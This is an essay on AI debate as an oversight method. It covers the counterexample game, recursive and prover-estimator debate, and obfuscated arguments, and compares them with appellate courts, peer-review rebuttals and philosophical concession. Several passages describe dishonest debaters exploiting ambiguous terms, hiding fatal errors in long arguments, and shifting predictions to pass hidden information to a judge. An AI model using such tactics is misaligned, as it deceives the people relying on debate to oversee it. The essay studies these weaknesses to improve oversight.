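Philosophy graduate students sometimes pass the time with a game in which one person defines a concept, another finds a case the definition gets wrong, and the first person repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play this game with 20 concepts, including friendship, games, lying and forgiveness. Each game began with a simple definition written by a philosopher.

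Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60%. When a person and Opus disagreed, Opus was more lenient in 96 of 108 cases. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". Opus also accepted a counterexample about children's make-believe with no fixed rules, citing psychologists and game theorists who count such play as a game, but four of the five people said it isn't one. Any two of the five people agreed with each other on between 57% and 78% of the counterexamples.

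Drucker and Mahowald also ran games of 50 rounds between models from three companies. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and since Opus is a lenient judge, the share that were sound was probably even lower. The models probably kept repairing faults that weren't there, usually by adding another exception. If the counterexamples had failed because the definitions had become hard to fault, accuracy should have kept rising.

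In an AI debate, a judge this lenient would do more harm than miscounting one point, because a spurious objection can lead the debaters to spend the rest of their turns on a part of the argument that had no flaw.

### Following one claim down

The rules of recursive debate narrow the dispute by making each round about one disputed claim from the round before. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a program and a second reviews it.

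1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls on a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the machines in actual use have a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

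The human judge looks up the version number and declares a winner without having read the program. If the reviewer is wrong about the version, the judge has learned only that this objection fails. To conclude that the program works, the judge must also assume that the reviewer looked hard for faults and chose the best objection available. (In some collaborative protocols, too, models look for such a decisive point, the crux of their disagreement.)

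A team at OpenAI developed rules for debates of this kind in late 2019, using human debaters and short, tricky physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in earlier free-form debates, the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from weak points, and even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Under the new rules, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then objected to the other's. The debaters conceded or challenged each objection. One challenged objection became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

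The dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a full tub. The debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total displacement, which used to include the bubble, does not, so no water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase at all. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest side struggled to explain the trick in 250 characters.

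Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. Unlike in a courtroom, a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't choose a meaning for "the iceberg" based on what would help later. If copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks the claim that this meaning makes false, and if their answers differ, the honest debater shows them to the judge. With language models, developers can do this by deleting the later messages before asking. Human debaters had to approximate it, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier round. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, which is believed to be larger. This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

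### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that even under these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that neither side could find.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the number is prime. The honest debater runs a quick test that proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater answers that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could soon find the factors, and nobody is publicly known to have done that. The honest debater can only guess, and must guess again each time the dishonest debater splits the range. By the end, they are almost certainly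 arguing about a range that contains no factor.

The honest debater may object that there is a mistake somewhere in the dishonest debater's argument. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the quick test works. If the judge accepts such objections, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, correct argument. If the judge ignores them, a dishonest debater can hide an error in a long argument.

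Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They worried more about the physics puzzles they were studying. For every one, they thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The debater makes a long series of claims, each building on the last. Each claim is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The opponent may well challenge a claim that is true and leave the false ones unchallenged.

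Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the argument done. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 30 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is only 74%. This evidence comes from a small team's experience with one set of puzzles, and they didn't measure how often obfuscation succeeds. They concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is small enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it.

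### What the later protocols guarantee

In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Alice defends an answer and must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Finding the error takes Bob little more work than writing the argument took Alice. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

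Human judgments vary, though, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict them. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. This version assumes that if the probability of every individual judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times ε, for some small K. The number of judgments the judge needs grows with the square of K.

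Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can abuse a "close enough" standard. It can shift each prediction slightly, still win, and over many rounds give the judge a good deal of information about something else. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only the verdict.

A bigger drawback is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system can be too long for the system to write out in a form people could check. The debaters then have to return to recursion, writing out only the part in dispute, which brings back the danger of obfuscation.

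Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by no longer asking Bob to find the error. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last round. If Alice is right about the direction, her reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was.

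Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false one, and he would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Under the newer rules, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way one level down, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation, because she can't show where Bob's error is any better than he can show where hers is.

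If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her from profiting on average over many questions, provided he has somewhat more computing power than she has. His work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have only a few. If Alice is honest, she can win whatever Bob does, but only if she can answer all the subclaims herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ times ε chance of being wrong. With ρ = 4 and no subclaim more than 5% likely to be wrong, the conclusion is at most 20% likely to be wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she can lose even though she is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept for the sake of safety. Their main theorem originally relied on a faulty definition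 of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

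For example, suppose Alice's conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If she says 66 do and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one. If she says only 50 do, a single bad paper could make the conclusion false. The table shows how the chance of catching her falls when every subclaim rests on an argument of the same form, three levels deep, and she hides as few errors as possible.

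| Alice's argument at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance of picking an error at one level | Chance of reaching an error after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it; a majority is enough | 17 | 1 in 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it; a majority is enough | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 papers support it; all are needed | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

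With the 66-paper argument, about 175 repetitions would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time, even though there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With the other two arguments, repetition would save Bob little or no work compared with checking every claim.

Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not whether any subclaim is true. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. Any such method needs a number of judgments that grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels, so better rules alone won't solve the problem of sensitive arguments. Another line of research drops the opponent.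 *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system proves its answer to the judge.

### How appellate courts limit the question

Appeals lawyers also narrow disputes, but they do it before the argument starts. Under the US federal rules, the appellant's opening brief must list the issues and state a standard of review for each, which sets how wrong the lower court must have been before the judges may reverse it. An appellant usually forfeits any issue left out of that brief.

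| What the appellant disputes | Usual standard | What the appeal judges ask |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling on the law | De novo | Was the ruling right? |
| A trial judge's finding of fact | Clear error | Are we firmly convinced that it was a mistake? |
| A discretionary decision, such as whether to admit evidence | Abuse of discretion | Was it outside the range of reasonable choices? |
| A jury's verdict | Sufficiency of the evidence | Could a reasonable jury have reached it? |

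Suppose a trial judge believed a witness who said that the traffic light was red. The appeal judges, who never saw the witness, have to decide only whether that finding was plainly mistaken, not what colour the light was, and they can often do this from the written record. Even if the appellant proves an error, they will normally uphold the decision if the error made no difference to the result. This harmless-error rule is similar to multiplying an objection's strength by its centrality, because both give little weight to a conclusive objection to an unimportant point.

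A standard of review also settles who loses when the judges remain unsure, as they may when an argument is obfuscated. On an appeal about facts, the objecting party loses. In the recursive debates of 2019 and 2020, the objector also lost if they couldn't find the error, and dishonest debaters exploited this rule. In prover-estimator debate, the side that built the argument loses instead if neither side can find a flaw. Courts can reasonably favour the existing decision because a trial judge or jury has already examined the evidence with some care. In AI debate, no neutral party has done this, and the answer under attack may come from the system the judge has most reason to doubt.

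### Whether philosophical arguments are stable enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the stability assumption to hold where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. This is only partly true of law. The evidence that a defendant was at the scene may come from a dozen sources, and losing one may not matter much. But the prosecution must prove every element of the crime, so the defence needs to defeat only one. With four elements, ρ is 4 at that level, which is still manageable.

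Philosophers' arguments often have the same form, with a few premises that must all be true, so ρ equals the number of premises. If an argument has three premises, each of those rests on three more, and each of those on three more, there are 27 claims at the bottom. Checking one at random finds a single error one time in 27, which is no better than reading them all, though a judge could read 27 claims. With five premises per claim and six levels, there are 15,625 claims at the bottom, and the protocols would offer no practical help.

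Stability also depends on which side someone is defending. The claim that justified true belief is always knowledge covers every possible case, so one exception refutes it. Gettier needed only one such exception, which a reader could consider in a minute. Debate with a limited judge should therefore suit critics of a general theory better than its defenders.

Philosophers can make a conclusion more stable by giving several arguments for it, each sufficient alone. If the conclusion is false, each argument must contain an error, so Bob can examine any of them and have an error to find. The benefit is smaller when the arguments share a premise, as arguments for the same philosophical view often do, because one mistake can then undermine them all. Cooper and colleagues suspect that obfuscated arguments are at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included the clarity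 score partly for that reason. The score should identify vague critiques, but an argument can be clear at every step and still be so long that its error is hard to find.

Even a stable argument has to end in something the judge can get right. In the programming example, that was a version number. In philosophy, it is often an intuition about a case, such as whether Smith knew, or what David Chalmers calls a deniable premise, which opponents can reject without doing too much damage to their own position. Drucker and Mahowald's raters often disagreed about far more ordinary cases than Smith's. The doubly-efficient protocol can handle such disagreement, because Alice may predict that 70% of people will say that Smith didn't know, and a poll can confirm this. But the judge has then checked only what people think about Smith, so a philosopher who agrees with the other 30% has no reason to concede.

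## What the reply adds after the objection

In the holiday debate, Alice's passport objection would have won if Bob hadn't been able to reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues let debates continue after an objection for this reason. But when Elasky and colleagues cut everything after the critic's opening from their debates, the judges did about as well as they did with the full debates.

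### Debates without the later speeches

The full version continued after the critic's opening with two rounds of speeches, in which the proposer could defend its solution and the critic could continue its argument. In the short version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. The table shows how much difference the later speeches made.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain of full debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Verdicts that changed when the judge saw the later speeches | Change in the judge's error rate (points) |
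|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 36 of 976 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 1 of 120 | −0.8 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 7 of 119 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 63 of 982 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 132 of 988 | −0.2 |

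In the last pairing, the speeches did change the judge's verdicts, mostly in the proposer's favour. Of the 132 changed verdicts, 104 went from rejecting the solution to accepting it. The proposer's defence won acceptance for about as many wrong solutions as right ones. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% of all verdicts to 7.5%, but wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

One likely reason replies did so little elsewhere is that they had little to correct. A proposer with a correct solution needs a reply mainly when the critic raises a false objection, and critics objected to a correct solution in under 2% of grid-puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of code debates. Even a good reply did not always settle the dispute. In one grid debate, the critic claimed that a row contained an illegal 7. The proposer quoted the row, which had a 6 in that place, but the critic repeated the claim.

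Replies may matter more on questions that attract more spurious objections. In Drucker and Mahowald's counterexample game, people rejected about two thirds of the counterexamples they judged. Letting a player defend the original definition might have prevented many pointless repairs.

### What the critic and the judge must each do

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why two of the five pairings failed while the others succeeded. The critic must assess solutions better than the unaided judge, and the judge must check the critic's objections. The debaters in all five pairings found checking easier than solving, so that alone isn't enough. In the two pairings that failed, the critic's score was at most 0.7 points above the judge's own.

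In one programming problem, the task was to produce a tree, a set of points joined in branches, with a given total size. Each point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts from it, including itself, so a tree with three points has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's code accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample cases and approved the code. When the critic pointed out that n points need a total of at least 2n − 1, the judge checked the objection with its own three-point test and found the fault.

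The judge gpt-oss-20B did much worse with a similar objection. A program should have printed 1 when the input was 0, but it printed 4. The critic named this input in its last speech but misreported what the program would print. The judge drew up a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review how judges reached their correct verdicts. In full debates, the three judges that benefited had done their own checking 91% to 100% of the time. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and the rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 67% to 53%. The critic's presence apparently led these two judges to do less checking. No person checked Claude's labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is better evidence than the exact rates.

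Where both conditions held, debate produced fewer approvals of wrong solutions than consultancy did. As a share of all verdicts, these approvals fell from 16.0% under consultancy to 8.7% under debate for the large Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. In training, each such approval would have rewarded a wrong answer.

A critic helps a stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the 122B debater, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the debate score hardly changed. The original judge's instructions had also lowered the consultancy score. With simpler instructions, the advantage was 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the sounder estimate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference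 to the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse.

Developers could find out whether a critic is likely to help by comparing it with the unaided judge on problems with known answers and seeing whether the judge checks the critic's claims. One critique per solution seems to be enough for labelling answers to problems like these, and it takes less compute than a full debate. The experiment leaves open whether replies are useful when developers train the debaters on the verdicts.

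### Author responses in peer review

Several conferences have kept reviewers' scores from before and after the authors responded, which roughly show how much replies sway human judges. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of 3,870 reviews, 245 ended with a higher overall score, 248 with a lower one, and 3,377 with the same one. Most changes were one point on a six-point scale, but they clustered near the borderline, where one point can decide whether a paper is accepted.

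Even these changes may have little to do with the authors' responses, because reviewers see one another's reviews at the same stage. Gao and colleagues built a simple statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. Always predicting no change gave a macro-F1 of 0.301. Features of the author's response, such as its length, politeness and specificity, raised this to 0.336. The reviewers' initial scores alone gave 0.526, and everything together gave 0.540. The best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others, with reviewers moving towards the group. The response mattered slightly more for borderline papers. The response features are crude, though, and could easily miss a short, decisive answer to an objection.

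Authors expect more from responding than this. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that score changes at the 2018 meeting probably affected acceptance for 6.6% of papers. It also cites a survey of authors at a 2017 security conference that didn't allow responses. About 30% of less experienced authors and 20% of experienced ones thought they could have persuaded their reviewers to accept their papers.

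More recent figures come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that 81% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Nearly all the others rose. Even a modest number of changes can alter which papers rank highest. Almost a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the responses had dropped out of it afterwards, and ICLR accepts roughly 30% of submissions.

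Scores tended to rise when authors clarified a point with evidence and to stay the same when their defence was vague. But many scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, before authors had much time to answer. In 2025, authors also joined the discussion of 96% of the reviews whose scores rose and 66% of those whose scores did not change, perhaps because authors with hopeless scores saw no point in writing. Kargaran and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. Some reviewers may also be reluctant to change their first score.

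ICLR came close to running the missing experiment by accident. In November 2025, a software fault exposed the names of authors and reviewers, and outsiders harassed some reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored every review to its state before the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. According to ICLR (2026), acceptance then followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years. But the replies could still influence decisions without changing any scores, because the new chairs had read them and ICLR had told the chairs to consider the authors' comments and estimate where the discussion would have ended. The result therefore doesn't show that replies make little difference.

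Gao and colleagues propose hiding each reviewer's review from the others, so that reviewers could respond only to the author, and the chair would weigh disagreements. They want to reduce conformity, but a conference that did this for a random half of its papers would also learn how much the author's response alone changes reviewers' judgments.

### Criticism that readers never see

A reviewer or a debate judge has the other side's text, but someone who reads a published article may never learn that anyone objected to it. Scientists often call a published criticism a rebuttal, although in AI debate it would be called an objection. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn studied seven prominent fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* and the 24 rebuttals to them. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports 2,982 citations of the seven papers and 323 of the rebuttals.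 On average, an original received 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) also reports that citations of the originals did not fall after the rebuttals appeared, and that only about 5% of those citations were critical. Authors who didn't cite a rebuttal accepted the original without question, while those who did were mostly neutral about it. Some cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the paper it attacked.

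Seven papers in one field are a small sample, and larger studies have found some effect. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. They estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% decline in citations. Citations fall much further when a journal retracts, or formally withdraws, a paper. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, found that retracted papers fell from about five citations a year to two, while similar papers that were not retracted rose from four to five.

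Citations are an imperfect measure, since an author may cite a paper because it is disputed. But the differences make sense if a correction works mainly when readers can't miss it. AI debate has an advantage here, because the judge receives the objection along with the answer. That advantage disappears if developers later show users only the answer.

### Who speaks last

Whoever speaks last can say something that nobody answers. Appeal courts give this advantage to the appellant, who has the harder task of getting a decision overturned. Under Rule 28 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, neither side may file another brief after the appellant's reply without the court's permission. The appellant also opens and concludes the oral argument.

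Judges normally refuse to consider an argument that first appears in the reply brief, because the appellee would have no chance to respond. Suppose the opening brief argues that the trial judge should have excluded a letter, and the appellee answers that the letter made no difference to the verdict. The appellant may use the reply to explain why it did, but not to add that the trial judge also misdirected the jury. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a new point concerns their own jurisdiction, and they can let the appellee file an extra brief.

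Wolfman's high opinion of the reply brief comes from practice and is hard to test. A court decides an appeal once, with all the briefs in hand, so nobody sees what it would have decided without the reply. The reply may well matter more in appeals than in Elasky and colleagues' debates, because an appellee can raise several new reasons for upholding the decision, and the judges may not know the record well enough to see what is wrong with them.

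In AI debates, speaking second has been an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas both in turns and simultaneously. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second. The second debater could answer everything its opponent said, and nobody answered its last speech. The judge may also have given more weight to whatever it read last.

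Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous turns, in which each debater writes its speech for a round before seeing the other's. This removes the advantage of going second but leaves both final speeches unanswered. In the gpt-oss debate about the input 0, for example, the critic did not make its best objection until the last round, when the proposer could no longer reply. If the objection had been false, the judge would have had to find that out without the proposer's help.

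A ban on new arguments in the last round, like the ban on new arguments in reply briefs, would help if the judge could recognise a new argument. Recognising one should be easier in recursive debate, where each round concerns one claim the debaters have already identified. Developers can also run every debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time. This balances the advantage of speaking last across many debates, but it leaves the judge with two conflicting verdicts when the order decides the result.

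Speaking first may matter less. *The Review Lottery* (2026) cites a large randomised trial by Stelmakh and colleagues, who found no evidence that the reviewer who opens a discussion disproportionately influences its outcome.

### The case for replying anyway

The philosopher Saul Smilansky argued in 2021 that philosophers have some duty to reply to one another's papers. The duty is strongest when a paper discusses your work, because you know that work best and publishing a claim makes you answerable for it. It can also fall on the only expert in a neglected subject, or on somebody unusually well placed to criticise a dangerous view. Everyone else has a looser duty to reply occasionally, which Smilansky thinks most philosophers neglect. Replying matters, he argues, because philosophers test claims through published papers and replies, so errors that nobody answers tend to spread.

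Smilansky grants that this puts the heaviest burden on the people whose time is most valuable, and suggests lighter teaching loads to compensate. He also blames journals. Most accept replies only to their own articles, so an author whose reply is rejected usually has nowhere else to send it.

The fisheries papers are a problem for this argument, because two dozen published criticisms did little to change how other scientists used the originals. Smilansky could answer that this is a reason to make replies easier to find. He is also concerned with a longer process, in which a reply that persuades no one this year may help a reader in ten years, whereas the judge in an AI debate reads the exchange once.

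Replies could also be useful without changing any verdict. A critic who expects a reply may check an objection before making it, or drop a weak one. If this deterrent worked perfectly, the remaining objections would all be sound, the replies would have nothing to correct, and deleting them would not change the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues' result is consistent with this. In one of the debates they print in full, the critic is told that the two sides will go on to discuss the solution. If they used the same instructions when they cut the later speeches, critics would still have expected replies.

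Two comparisons would separate these effects. The first would measure the effect of expecting a reply. Researchers would tell some critics to expect a reply and others that there would be none, show the judge only the objections, and compare the judge's accuracy and the number of spurious objections between the two groups. The second would measure the effect of the reply itself on the judge's accuracy, by taking a fixed set of objections and showing the judge replies to a random half of them.

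A model that is only prompted isn't penalized when a reply exposes a bad objection, so the first comparison should also include trained critics. Developers could train one critic with rewards based on verdicts reached before the proposer replies, and another with rewards based on verdicts reached afterwards. They would then compare the two critics' opening objections on new problems.

The tasks would need to produce enough spurious objections to measure. In the 982 code debates with gpt-oss-120B, the critic objected to a correct solution in about 29. Even if the prospect of a reply halved that number, at most 15 or so verdicts would change, too few to distinguish from chance. Contested definitions, like those in the counterexample game, would make better tasks.

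## How concession is recorded, rewarded and punished

In Elasky and colleagues' grid debate, the critic kept insisting on an illegal 7. It could have admitted the mistake, as we would expect a colleague to, but a debater usually gains nothing by doing so, and the rules may give it no way to.

### What a concession gives away

Someone who concedes a point grants one claim but keeps defending their conclusion. In the holiday debate, Alice could grant that an expedited passport takes only two weeks and then argue that it costs too much. To concede the case, she would have to agree that the traveller should go to Bali.

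A writer can also appear to concede a point they never disputed. "To be sure, hygiene matters," an essayist writes, before arguing that Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) put questions from New York Times opinion debates to five language models. Asked about cleanliness, all five made this argument, granting that basic hygiene matters and recommending moderation, as did two of the nine human contributors. In debates with two clear sides, 63% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76% of the human ones.

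A judge can tell a real concession from an empty one by asking what the opponent no longer has to prove. Suppose Bob argues for a holiday in Bali and Alice argues against it. If Alice grants that the passport will arrive in time, Bob can drop that part of his argument, but he still has just as much to prove if she grants only that Bali has its charms.

### Rules for granting and taking back

Medieval logicians had a game, the *obligationes*, with exact rules about what a player must concede. An opponent proposes a statement, usually false, and the respondent agrees to defend it. The opponent then puts forward further statements one at a time, and the respondent loses by falling into contradiction. Under the rules Walter Burley set out in the early fourteenth century, the respondent must grant whatever follows from the original statement together with the answers given so far, and must deny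 whatever conflicts with them. The respondent answers any other statement from actual knowledge, granting it if they know it is true, denying it if they know it is false, and doubting it if they are unsure.

Suppose a respondent in Paris accepts "You are in Rome". The opponent then puts forward "Either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The respondent grants this because it neither follows from the first statement nor conflicts with it, and it is true, since the respondent is in Paris. The opponent then puts forward "You are a bishop", which now follows, so the respondent has to grant that too. If the opponent had put forward "You are a bishop" before the either-or statement, the respondent would have denied it.

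The respondent made no mistake in either order, so a listener could learn nothing about bishops from the concession. Roger Swyneshed, writing in the 1330s, removed the problem by testing each statement only against the original one. But under his rule a respondent can grant "You are in Rome" and "You are a student" separately and still deny "You are in Rome and you are a student".

Charles Hamblin revived the study of such games in *Fallacies* (1970). He gave each speaker a commitment store, a public list of statements the speaker has to stand by, whether or not they believe them. An assertion goes into the speaker's store, and also into the listener's unless the listener objects or asks for a reason, so silence counts as conceding. Speakers can retract a statement by declaring that they are no longer committed to it.

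Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), separated two kinds of commitment that Hamblin had treated alike. If you assert something, you must defend it when challenged. If you merely concede it, your opponent may use it as a premise, but you don't have to argue for it.

| Move | Change to Vera's store | Change to Tom's store |
|---|---|---|
| Vera asserts that the poet wrote the letter | Adds "the poet wrote it", to defend | None |
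| Tom asks why, and Vera answers that the handwriting matches | Adds "the handwriting matches", to defend | None |
| Tom concedes that it matches | None | Adds "the handwriting matches", conceded |
| Tom asserts that the letter mentions a railway station that opened after the poet died | None | Adds the claim about the station, to defend |
| Vera checks the dates and concedes this | Adds the claim about the station, conceded | None |
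| Tom says that her commitments conflict, and Vera retracts her first claim | Removes "the poet wrote it" | None |

Tom conceded only a point, while Vera gave up her case. Both are still committed to the claim that the handwriting matches, so they may now ask who could have imitated it. Vera might instead have taken back her concession about the station, perhaps after finding an older station with the same name. Walton and Krabbe allow such retractions in their permissive dialogues but largely forbid them in their rigorous ones, where a player must be able to build on what the other has granted. A strict rule prevents endless evasion, but it also holds people to concessions they made by mistake.

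Hamblin's default has a drawback when space is short. Competitive debaters sometimes read out many weak arguments very fast, because judges may treat any that go unanswered as conceded. An AI debater with a word limit could do the same.

### Three philosophers who changed their minds

In June 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, who had spent over twenty years trying to derive arithmetic from logic. One of Frege's axioms, Basic Law V, in effect allowed any condition to define a collection. Russell pointed out that the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. Frege replied within a week, accepting the contradiction and admitting that it shook the basis of his work. The second volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was already in press, so he added an afterword that explained the problem and proposed a weaker axiom.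 He took years to give up the project. Later logicians showed that the weaker axiom fails too.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's reversal was slower. In 1985 she held that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she imagined a bystander who could also turn it onto himself. She thought he need not sacrifice himself, but that if he won't, he may not sacrifice the one person instead. She then argued that a bystander without that choice may not turn the trolley onto the one person either, because someone who wouldn't give up his own life may not take another's to save the five. Thomson credited Alexander Friedman, whose doctoral thesis had suggested that philosophers kept failing to justify turning the trolley because it isn't permissible.

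Frank Jackson's knowledge argument (1982) concerns Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new, so Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts. He also held that the felt quality of an experience has no physical effects. By 1998 he had abandoned the argument, partly because if the look of red has no physical effects, it can't have caused him to write about it, and it is hard to see how he could know about it. He had discussed a related worry in 1982 and thought he could answer it. He had also come to trust the physical sciences more than his intuition about Mary, and he later developed an account of where the argument fails.

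Frege conceded in response to a short proof from his own axioms, and he could check every step. Thomson conceded in response to a new case and a principle that applied its lesson to the old one. Jackson weighed his conclusion against everything else he believed, and his reasoning would be the hardest of the three to reproduce in front of a judge. Many philosophers still accept the arguments Thomson and Jackson gave up, so an author's concession is fairly weak evidence about the claim itself.

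Frege, Thomson and Jackson did not suffer much for conceding. Thomson and Jackson published well-known articles explaining their reversals, and Russell wrote in 1962 that he knew of nothing to compare with Frege's dedication to truth. But people remember these cases partly because they are unusual, and survey evidence suggests that philosophers seldom change their views.

### Concession in court

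American courts often treat silence much as Hamblin did. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished forfeiture, where a party fails to raise a point in time, from waiver, where a party knowingly gives it up. If a trial judge wrongly admits a letter as evidence and the defence lawyer forgets to object, the defendant forfeits the point. An appeal court can still correct the error if it was obvious, affected the outcome and seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings. If the lawyer asked the judge to admit the letter, the defendant has waived the point and normally can't raise it on appeal.

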